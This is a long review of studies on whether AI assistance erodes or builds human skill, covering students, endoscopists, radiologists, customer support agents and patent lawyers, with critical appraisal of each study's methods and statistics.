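Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a mathematical model. A student divides effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. The student learns from both, and wants to know the topic as well as to hand in a good essay. AI can act as a tutor, which makes each bit of research teach more, or it can write the essay. In simplified form, the effect of AI on what the student learns is:

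*Change in knowledge = T − m(D + L)*

*T* is the gain from tutoring for a student who still writes the essay. *m* is 1 if the student has the AI write it and 0 if not. *D* is the learning the student loses by delegating, because an essay gives students a reason to read as well as write. *L* is the part of *T* the student also loses by delegating, since a student who does less research gets less out of a tutor.

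To take invented numbers, suppose that tutoring adds 8 points to a student's test score, *D* is 10 points and *L* is 3. A student who writes the essay gains 8 points, while one who delegates it to the chatbot loses 5. The class gains an average of 6.7 points if one student in ten delegates the essay, but loses 1.1 if seven in ten do. The same chatbot could therefore help one class and harm another.

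In the model, students are more likely to delegate if they put little value on knowing the subject or have other uses for their time. They may even hand in an AI essay worse than one they would have written themselves, because it saves effort. The choice to delegate therefore depends partly on rewards. In this experiment, every correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn as well as to produce a good essay. A course that grades only the essay gives students less reason to learn.

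The researchers built the model to fit results they already had, so those results are not an independent test of it. The model also assumes that tutoring never reduces learning, which the generation effect gives some reason to doubt.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, reports a less favourable result from 120 business students at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT as they liked, for instance to explain ideas or structure the talk. The others were told to use only sources such as textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches.

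About 45 days later, Barcaui gave the students a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 students from the ChatGPT group who took it got 57.5 percent right, and the 42 from the other group got 68.5 percent. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.24 to 1.12).

The students who used ChatGPT also said they had studied less, 3.2 hours on average compared with 5.8. After adjusting for study time, Barcaui still found a gap of 6.5 percentage points and concluded that AI harmed learning in some way besides reducing study time.

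That conclusion is weak. The adjustment compares the groups at about 4.5 hours of study, which was unusually long for the ChatGPT group and unusually short for the other. Few students in either group studied for close to 4.5 hours, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic. The hours also come from students' own reports. The experiment is better evidence that free access to ChatGPT reduced what these students remembered than that it made each hour of study less useful.

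The study has other limitations. Nearly 30 percent of the students did not take the test, though the share was similar in both groups. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, and if some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger. Each student was responsible for one topic, but the paper also describes everyone as studying the same set. Because the test covered all the topics, it is unclear how much of it any student had prepared for.

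Barcaui gave no test straight after the talks, so the students who used ChatGPT may have forgotten faster or learned less in the first place. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100 percent, which is an assumption. Some of the published statistics are also inconsistent. The averages and standard deviations for study time imply a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 11, but the paper gives 4.9. The main result is large enough to take seriously, but it needs replication.

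### Brain recordings of essay writers

A smaller study has been at the centre of a public debate about whether ChatGPT harms the brain. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of participants' brains through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Overall, connectivity was strongest in people without tools and weakest in those with ChatGPT.

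According to a passage from the study in the blog post *Seriously?*, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT also failed to quote their own essays correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The blog post notes that their most common request was for ChatGPT to write the essay (97 times), followed by requests for guidance (43).

The generation effect would predict this trouble with quoting. The trouble does not show whether people understood the subject or could write a good essay about it.

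The claim of lasting harm rests on a fourth session, which only 18 people completed. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools used it. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign that these users were not fully engaged. They call the supposed long-term harm "cognitive debt". *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, repeats the finding as "lingering effects".

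Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the study is too small for the number of comparisons it makes. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 separate analyses of the brain data, and their paper does not clearly explain how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests can produce. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

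The brain measure is also hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that it counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. Lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. They also note that people who used a search engine could quote their own essays as well as people without tools, which suggests that relying on outside help is not harmful in itself.

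Even a larger version of this study could not show that ChatGPT had damaged anyone's ability to write. That would require measuring how well people wrote before they used it, and the study's main comparisons were between groups. By the fourth session, the people who had worked without tools had written three unaided essays in the study, while the ChatGPT users had written none. Any difference could come from this missed practice, which would mean the ChatGPT users had failed to gain skill rather than lost it. The topics in the fourth session were also familiar, and no group continued with its original tool on a familiar topic for comparison. A single later session also cannot show whether a difference lasts.

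### An AI tutor and an active physics class

Students can learn more from an AI tutor than from good classroom teaching. Contractor and Reyes, in their review of earlier experiments, cite Kestin and colleagues (2025), who found that students in a college physics course learned more with a specially designed AI tutor than with active learning. Active learning is a demanding comparison, since physics students in Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment learned more from it than from polished lectures.

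Kestin and colleagues showed that one way of teaching with AI can beat a good class, but their result does not mean that students will learn more if they ask ChatGPT for answers. They based their tutor on research about teaching, so its success may owe as much to that design as to AI. They also let study time vary and did not compare the tutor with students working alone without AI.

### Why the results differ

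Contractor and Reyes compared their result with those of 14 other randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). They excluded studies of working professionals and of online participants from the general public, so the average omits the Trio experiment and the fractions experiments with GPT-5, but it also omits the cover-letter experiments, where AI helped. Barcaui's experiment is also missing, although it seems to meet all their criteria, and including it would have lowered the average.

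**Study time** is the clearest difference between the Middlebury and Brazilian experiments. Students at Middlebury had 35 minutes and could not leave early, so they gained little by finishing sooner. The Brazilian students could stop whenever their talk was ready, and those with ChatGPT reported spending 45 percent less time on it.

Both results could therefore be right. At Middlebury, students without AI scored about 31 percent before they studied and 50 percent a week later, a rise of 19 points. AI access added another 3.9 points, about a fifth of that rise. If learning were proportional to study time, students who learned a fifth more per hour but cut their hours by more than about 17 percent would learn less overall. This calculation is rough because the tests had different questions and the first hour of study probably teaches more than later hours.

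A study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) fits this explanation. Contractor and Reyes report that the loss in exam scores associated with AI was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. However, careful students may take longer and also do better in exams, so the comparison does not prove that the extra time protected them.

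When study time is fixed, using a chatbot does not guarantee a benefit. The Turkish students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than their classmates, though their lessons were the same length. In an experiment by Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), 572 students had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practiced for about 20 minutes. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those without it and did no better on the test.

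The type of task may explain some of this. When students practise exercises, an AI system can do the work they are supposed to learn to do. When they read about CRISPR, it can explain a difficult passage, but they still have to understand the explanation. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave students in Berlin an AI tutor for studying passages from an economics textbook, and it raised their scores by 0.34 standard deviations. Bassner and colleagues (2026) found that programming students did better on an exercise with AI but learned no more from it. But Barcaui's students were also learning about a subject rather than practising exercises, so the type of task cannot explain every negative result.

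In the Berlin experiment, students who had the tutor from the start gained 0.34 standard deviations. Those who could use it only after ten minutes of reading gained 0.13, which could be due to chance. This does not support Barcaui's recommendation that students first study without AI and use it only after testing themselves. It does fit the research on worked examples, in which beginners often learned more when help came first.

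The best evidence on how students should use AI comes from experiments that randomly vary the instructions or the design of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students learned more when the instructions or design steered them towards doing more of the thinking, with gains of 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish experiment, where the version that withheld answers also had access to the correct solutions.

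In the other two studies, guidance made no clear difference to how much students learned. Bassner and colleagues found that a tutor designed to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave some Esperanto students written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. Those students pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve.

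## Endoscopists working without AI after months with it

Endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube, may have decades of experience, so they have more skill to lose than students who use a chatbot to study a new subject. Many now work with AI that marks suspicious growths on their screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported that experienced endoscopists in Poland found such growths less often without AI once they had begun using it on some days. AI may not have caused the drop, and if it did, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability. The study may therefore not support the claim by Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that it "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

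### Adenomas and the detection rate

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a tube with a camera through the large intestine and inspects the lining, mainly while drawing the tube back out. Polyps are growths on the lining, and the type called adenomas can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers, but they are easy to miss. AI systems analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

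A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 people has a rate of 28 percent, however many adenomas each person had. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after the procedure.

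AI usually raises the adenoma detection rate in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials with an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. Patients may benefit too. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, Butt and colleagues found that 0.11 percent of US patients developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 percent before it. Other improvements in care over those years could explain part of the difference.

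The rate also depends on the patients' age. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones. A doctor who starts seeing younger patients will therefore have a lower rate even if their skills haven't declined.

### Four Polish centres before and after AI

The Polish study covered 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres were part of a randomised trial of AI in screening, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to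 adjust.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients they examined on AI-free days, 39 more than they did. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

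The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as they had before (0.063 per colonoscopy compared with 0.062). They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous adenomas. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres introduced AI, so there was no comparison group without it. Dominitz and colleagues' study of US veterans' hospitals and clinics had one. Detection rose by 4.2 points at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI and fell by 0.7 points at 97 that had not yet received it. Detection at a Polish centre with about 200 colonoscopies in three months could easily change by more than 0.7 points for reasons unrelated to AI.

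Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study did not count screening procedures, which weakens this objection. Many of the extra colonoscopies probably replaced screening procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than these figures suggest.

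A change in the patients is a more serious possibility, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Age and sex do not explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), but even a drop of ten percentage points in the share aged 60 or over would have lowered the detection rate by only about two percentage points. The later group also included more men (45 percent, compared with 38), who have more adenomas than women. However, the records lacked the reason for the colonoscopy in 35 percent of cases before AI arrived and 40 percent afterwards, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it.

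At these centres, the date of the procedure determined whether doctors used AI. The lower unaided detection rate is therefore unlikely to have much to do with doctors saving AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps.

The detection rate with AI gives more reason for doubt. In a separate randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If the Polish patients and doctors had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, no higher than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with and without AI, or perhaps the doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using AI.

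Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that using AI affected the doctors, and argue that this effect could also distort randomised trials. If doctors who use AI on some days get worse on the days without it, the trials will overstate AI's benefit. The US study avoids this problem because its comparison facilities had no AI, and it still found a benefit of about 5 points. That is less than the 8.1 points in the earlier trials, as we would expect if Budzyń and colleagues are right, but the studies also differed in their patients and in how consistently doctors used the AI.

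Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the whole fall (p = 0.0089), but it may have exaggerated it. The two centres with the highest rates at the start, 29 and 40 percent, fell the most, by 8 and 12 points. Their rates would have fallen somewhat anyway if they had started with an unusually good three months. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two thirds of the 39 missing patients. The 14 male endoscopists went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The difference between the two groups' falls could be due to chance.

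Budzyń and colleagues accept most of these limitations. In their reply to letters about the study, they described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They prefer a randomised crossover design, in which each doctor works under both conditions in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lasting changes in unaided performance only in the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

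### Lost skill or reduced attention

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost some perceptual skill, so that they no longer recognised a faint adenoma when they looked straight at it. Or they may have kept the skill but searched less carefully, because they were used to the AI drawing a box around anything important. Adenomas would be missed in both cases, but the second would be neither skill decay nor failure to acquire a skill.

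| | Lost perceptual skill | Reduced attention |
|---|---|---|
| How fast it appears | Gradually, as practice falls away | Within days or weeks, once the habit forms |
| How fast it goes after AI is removed | Gradually, with practice | Quickly, once the doctor adjusts |
| Effect of regular unaided work | Should prevent most of the loss | May not help if habits carry over from days with AI |
| Likely remedy | Retraining | Reminders, or feedback on one's detection rate |

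Reduced attention fits the Polish doctors better than loss of skill does. They changed within three months, after an average of nearly 28 years in practice, and they kept working unaided, doing 47 percent of the colonoscopies in the later period with the AI off. Even people who stop using a movement skill altogether take more than six months on average to lose half the accuracy they gained in training. Osmani also doubted that doctors this experienced could lose a skill so fast, and suggested that they had changed their habits.

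Other studies show that people search differently while AI is helping them. Troya and colleagues found in 2022 that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) sees an equivalent danger in breast screening when the AI misses something, and describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, in 14 of which the AI had overlooked a finding. In such cases, radiologists working alone had 32 percent higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) than radiologists who used the AI.

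The AI was on in these experiments, just as the autopilot was on when Casner's pilots let their minds wander most. The Polish doctors did worse when the AI was off, and they could see that it was off. A habit of searching less can explain their results only if it carries over from one day to the next. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which would have shown whether they had begun to hurry.

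In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on scanning and more on exposing hidden parts of the intestine or judging which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods of work without it.

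Measuring doctors' performance without AI separately would reveal a problem, but the Polish result gives little support for AI-free days as a remedy. The doctors already worked without AI about half the time, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the cause was inattention, they may have needed a reason to search harder on those days, such as regular figures on how many adenomas they were finding.

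### Radiologists who stopped using AI

A small study of chest scans gives better evidence on recovery. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) followed three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. After they stopped using AI, they reread 980 scans without it that they had reported on before they had AI. Three months later, still without AI, they read the same scans again.

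They had originally reported a nodule on 37.8 percent of the scans. Just after they stopped using AI, the figure was 26.5 percent, and three months later it was 43.2 percent. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less.

We would expect this rebound if the radiologists had been relying on AI to draw their attention to small spots and then adjusted to working without it. But they could also have lost skill and regained it, because three months of unaided work is practice, and people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

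The original reports came from everyday clinical work and the later ones from rereading for a study, so the first drop may partly reflect different decisions about which tiny nodules to mention. The two rereadings are easier to compare, but the radiologists did the second only three months after seeing every scan in the first. Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which nodules were real, so the 43.2 percent could include more false alarms as well as more correct findings.

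### Unaided detection in Norway and Japan

Two larger studies of colonoscopy found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which they could record without waiting for a laboratory to identify the polyp. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

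| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the final phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Given a first-phase rate of 28.3 percent, that interval corresponds to a final rate of about 23 to 31 percent. A large lasting loss is unlikely, but a loss of five percentage points is still consistent with the data.

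Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Reduced attention would follow this pattern. The experienced doctors' final colonoscopies came, on average, about four months after those with AI, so a dip lasting a week or two would hardly have shown up in the results.

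But the results also fit the simpler possibility that AI did not harm the doctors in either country. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some disliked its sound alerts, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. However, if the Polish doctors missed mainly very small adenomas, as the radiologists did with nodules, the Norwegian measure would not have detected a similar loss.

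The Japanese study is a closer match to the Polish one because doctors alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms at one centre and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI arrived continued to improve at unaided detection, and the others did not change significantly.

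This is evidence against a large and lasting harm from part-time use of AI. However, the doctors had three years to improve through ordinary practice, and without a comparison group of colleagues who never used AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues suggest that the doctors may even have learned from the AI, but say that studies of the question differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle it.

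### Trainees who learn with AI

For trainees, the main risk is that they never learn the skill. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote to the journal at the same time as van de Sande and colleagues, fear that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings and never develop the search patterns of good endoscopists.

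The inexperienced Norwegians clearly performed better with AI (odds ratio 1.43, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but they showed no sign of lasting learning. In an analysis that compared doctors with themselves, the odds ratio afterwards was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which means no detectable change. Their overall rate afterwards, 36.3 percent, is misleading because it makes about half of the gain appear to have lasted. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so the others counted for more in the final average.

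The trainees did not get worse, but that is only partly reassuring. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, then AI held them back. The study had no group of trainees who never used AI, so we can't tell whether this happened. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies, in which case many of these doctors had little room left to improve.

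*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to endoscopists trained conventionally. It reports that those trained with AI had better quality measures in their later, independent work. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

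Surgical trainees have also kept skills they learned with AI guidance. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while the system displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. In a final test without the display, they did better than a control group on six measures. Unlike the learners whose lever stopped automatically at the target, the trainees had to control every movement themselves. They also had three sessions without guidance in which to find out what they could do alone.

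## Customer support agents and patent lawyers when the AI is switched off

Researchers had planned for the Polish and Japanese endoscopists to work without AI on some days. Most employers have no reason to switch off a tool that makes their staff more productive, so few studies show what workers can do without it. One large study of customer support relied on times when the software broke down. In another study, patent lawyers did a task without AI after working with it for three months. In both studies, some workers seem to have become better at working without AI, and neither found that AI made workers worse on average.

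### Suggested replies in support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions from small businesses in the United States by text chat. A typical chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong.

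The company gave some agents an assistant that ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its developers had trained it further on past chats, labeled to show which had gone well and which came from the company's best agents. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The suggestions appeared only to the agents, who could send, edit or ignore them.

Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because its developers could train only small groups. Support agents normally get faster with experience, so the researchers compared each agent's improvement with changes over the same months among agents without the assistant, and adjusted for how long each person had been in the job.

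With the assistant, agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15 percent increase on their earlier average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. The most skilled agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

New agents who had the assistant from the start solved about 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. But the faster group was measured while using the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for these results because the agents may have been learning or may only have been following good suggestions.

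### Outages as an unaided test

The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats that got no suggestions, normally 30 to 40 percent, rose to almost 100 percent that morning.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to test what agents could do without AI:

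1. They searched the developers' records for periods when an outage had affected many chats.
2. They selected the chats from those periods by agents who already had the assistant.
3. They compared the length of these chats with the length of chats from before the agents had the assistant. They used length because their data did not show whether each chat had ended with a solution.
4. They checked whether the difference depended on how long the agents had been using the assistant.

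When the assistant failed, agents' chats should have stayed shorter if they had learned from it, and returned to their old length or become even longer if they had only been relying on it.

When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15 percent shorter almost immediately. During outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. We would expect this pattern if agents were learning, since a suggestion can save time on the first day but people need longer to pick up a new way of working.

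The researchers also compared agents by how many suggestions they had followed in their first month, whether by copying them or typing something very similar. Agents who had followed the most suggestions became much faster during outages. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they had the assistant, even after months of access.

This is surprising at first, because the students and software developers who copied an AI's answers generally learned little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that support agents learned by seeing how customers reacted. For example, the assistant might prompt an agent to pause and sum up the problem so far. The agent has to try this to find out whether it works.

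The agents had also been getting little useful guidance from other people. Managers met each agent once a week and could review only a few chats. They often told agents to work faster without suggesting ways to do it, such as asking more questions at the start. An AI suggestion during a chat is much more specific, so it may teach more than this coaching, even if it would teach less than a good human trainer.

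### Weaknesses of the outage evidence

Outages have an advantage over a formal test because the agents were dealing with real customers and had no time to prepare. But the outages were not randomly assigned, so chats during them may have differed from other chats, and the results suggest that they did. Chats during outages were an estimated 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the agents had AI, a larger reduction than when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to have been faster without help than with it. The outages may have come when customers had simpler problems, or the estimates may overstate the reduction by chance, since outages were rare.

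The outage results may also include some agents who still had AI suggestions. An outage could affect agents who logged in after the crash but not colleagues who were already logged in, and the researchers selected periods when many chats were affected rather than only the affected chats.

The increase with exposure is also open to question, because agents who had used the assistant for three months may have experienced different outages from those who had used it for one month. If the later outages fell on days with easier problems, agents would seem to have learned more over time than they had.

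Comparing agents who followed suggestions with those who ignored them avoids some of these problems, because easier chats during outages should have helped both groups. But the agents chose how many suggestions to follow. Those with more than a year in the job followed 30 percent at first, compared with 37 percent for those with less than three months. The agents who ignored suggestions may therefore have included more experienced people, who had less to learn.

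Chat length is also only a rough measure of skill, because an agent can end a chat quickly by solving the problem or by giving up on it. When the assistant was working, agents solved about the same share of problems as before, so they were not just cutting chats short. The researchers could not check whether this was also true during outages.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the least skilled agents began to write more like the most skilled ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. This fits the idea that weaker agents were learning from the best, but they had access to the assistant at the time and may have just been sending its suggested replies.

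The outage analysis does not separate experienced agents from new ones, so it cannot show whether the best agents lost any skill. There is some reason for concern, because the best agents followed more suggestions over time even though they gained little from them. The company could test this by switching the assistant off for random agents on random days and recording whether they solved their customers' problems.

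### Three months of patent drafting

An experiment with patent lawyers included a planned test without AI. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and six Google researchers published it in 2026 as *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* A patent application describes an invention, and its claims define what the patent will protect. Careless wording can weaken that protection. For example, if a lawyer calls one part of a device "essential", a competitor may be able to avoid the patent by leaving that part out.

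Park (2026) reports in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly did patent work for Google, and 11 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use AI and 43 to work without it.

The AI group used InFlow, an experimental Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, insert new text, find inconsistencies, and comment on a draft as an editor, expert or reader would. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), these lawyers would use the tool in their daily work as well as in the experiment's drafting tasks. The other lawyers kept their usual legal software.

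For the drafting tasks, lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention and wrote five to seven claims and a detailed description. For the reviewing task, in which nobody could use AI, they corrected a fictional application full of errors of substance and style and listed its strengths and weaknesses. The table shows how much better the AI group did, in standard deviations.

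| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (without AI, with AI) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting after about 10 days | AI group | 35, 70 | 0.34 |
| Drafting after about 90 days | AI group | 31, 67 | 0.38 |
| Reviewing after about 90 days | Nobody | 29, 62 | 0.45 for seniors, none on average for juniors |

Two lawyers from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: whether the patent would stand up in court, its technical accuracy, how broad and flexible its claims were, its completeness and its clarity. Their scores agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.59.

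Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years of experience, gained more from drafting with AI than seniors did. On the unaided review, however, only the seniors who had used AI did better than seniors who had not. The juniors' average did not change, but their scores were more spread out.

Random assignment makes this result more convincing than the outage results, but the groups were small. Only 24 juniors finished the review, 17 who had used AI and 7 who had not. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained or lost a lot without the experiment detecting it. The same calculation gives about half a standard deviation for seniors, slightly more than their measured gain. Adjusting for differences between lawyers could narrow both margins, but the gap between seniors and juniors could still easily be due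 to chance.

About a third of the lawyers in each group did not finish the review. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, also notes that Google funded the work and that the lawyers used a custom tool, so other AI products may have different effects.

After three months of using AI, the lawyers never had to draft an application without it, so the experiment cannot show whether seniors had lost drafting skill or juniors had failed to acquire it. Autor's registered plan included a reviewing task in both rounds, but Park lists one only in the second, so it is also unclear how well these lawyers reviewed applications before they used AI.

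### Possible reasons for the gap between seniors and juniors

If the gap is real, one explanation is that AI gave the seniors more practice at reviewing. A lawyer who drafts with AI has to decide which of its sentences to keep. Seniors know enough to find the faults in a claim, so they may have practised this every day, while juniors may have accepted text because it sounded right.

A small study of 20 professionals, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Experts more often broke a task into parts, directed the AI and examined its work critically, while novices more often copied its text, delegated the work or checked it only superficially. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished. Junior lawyers with a deadline may therefore have had good reason to work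 in a way that taught them less.

Alternatively, AI may have helped some juniors and harmed others. Those who studied its drafts may have learned from them, while those who handed over the work may have missed practice. The two effects could cancel out in the average and still produce the wider spread of scores. But with only 17 juniors in the AI group, the spread could also be due to chance.

The task may also have favoured senior lawyers, since Autor and colleagues describe it as close to the judgment work that seniors usually do without AI. Juniors may have learned something about drafting that the review task did not measure.

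From research on worked examples, we would expect the opposite result, since beginners usually gain more from good examples than experts do. But a worked example in algebra shows each step, while a finished patent claim does not show why its author chose one word over another. A senior lawyer can often work out the reason, but a junior may not notice there was a choice.

Beginners in law can sometimes benefit from AI. In a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, law students used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an episode of the American Arbitration Association's podcast with one of the researchers, reports that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. About 100 students took part, and the comparison group could use AI only for final editing, according to the blog Midwest Frontier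 AI. The early use of AI may have helped students by improving their understanding of the materials for that exercise, so the result does not show that they became better at legal reasoning in general.

An experiment could test the first explanation by randomly choosing some juniors to write down the faults in each AI draft before they use it. If only those juniors got better at reviewing without AI, the way juniors use AI would be a more likely cause than their lack of experience.

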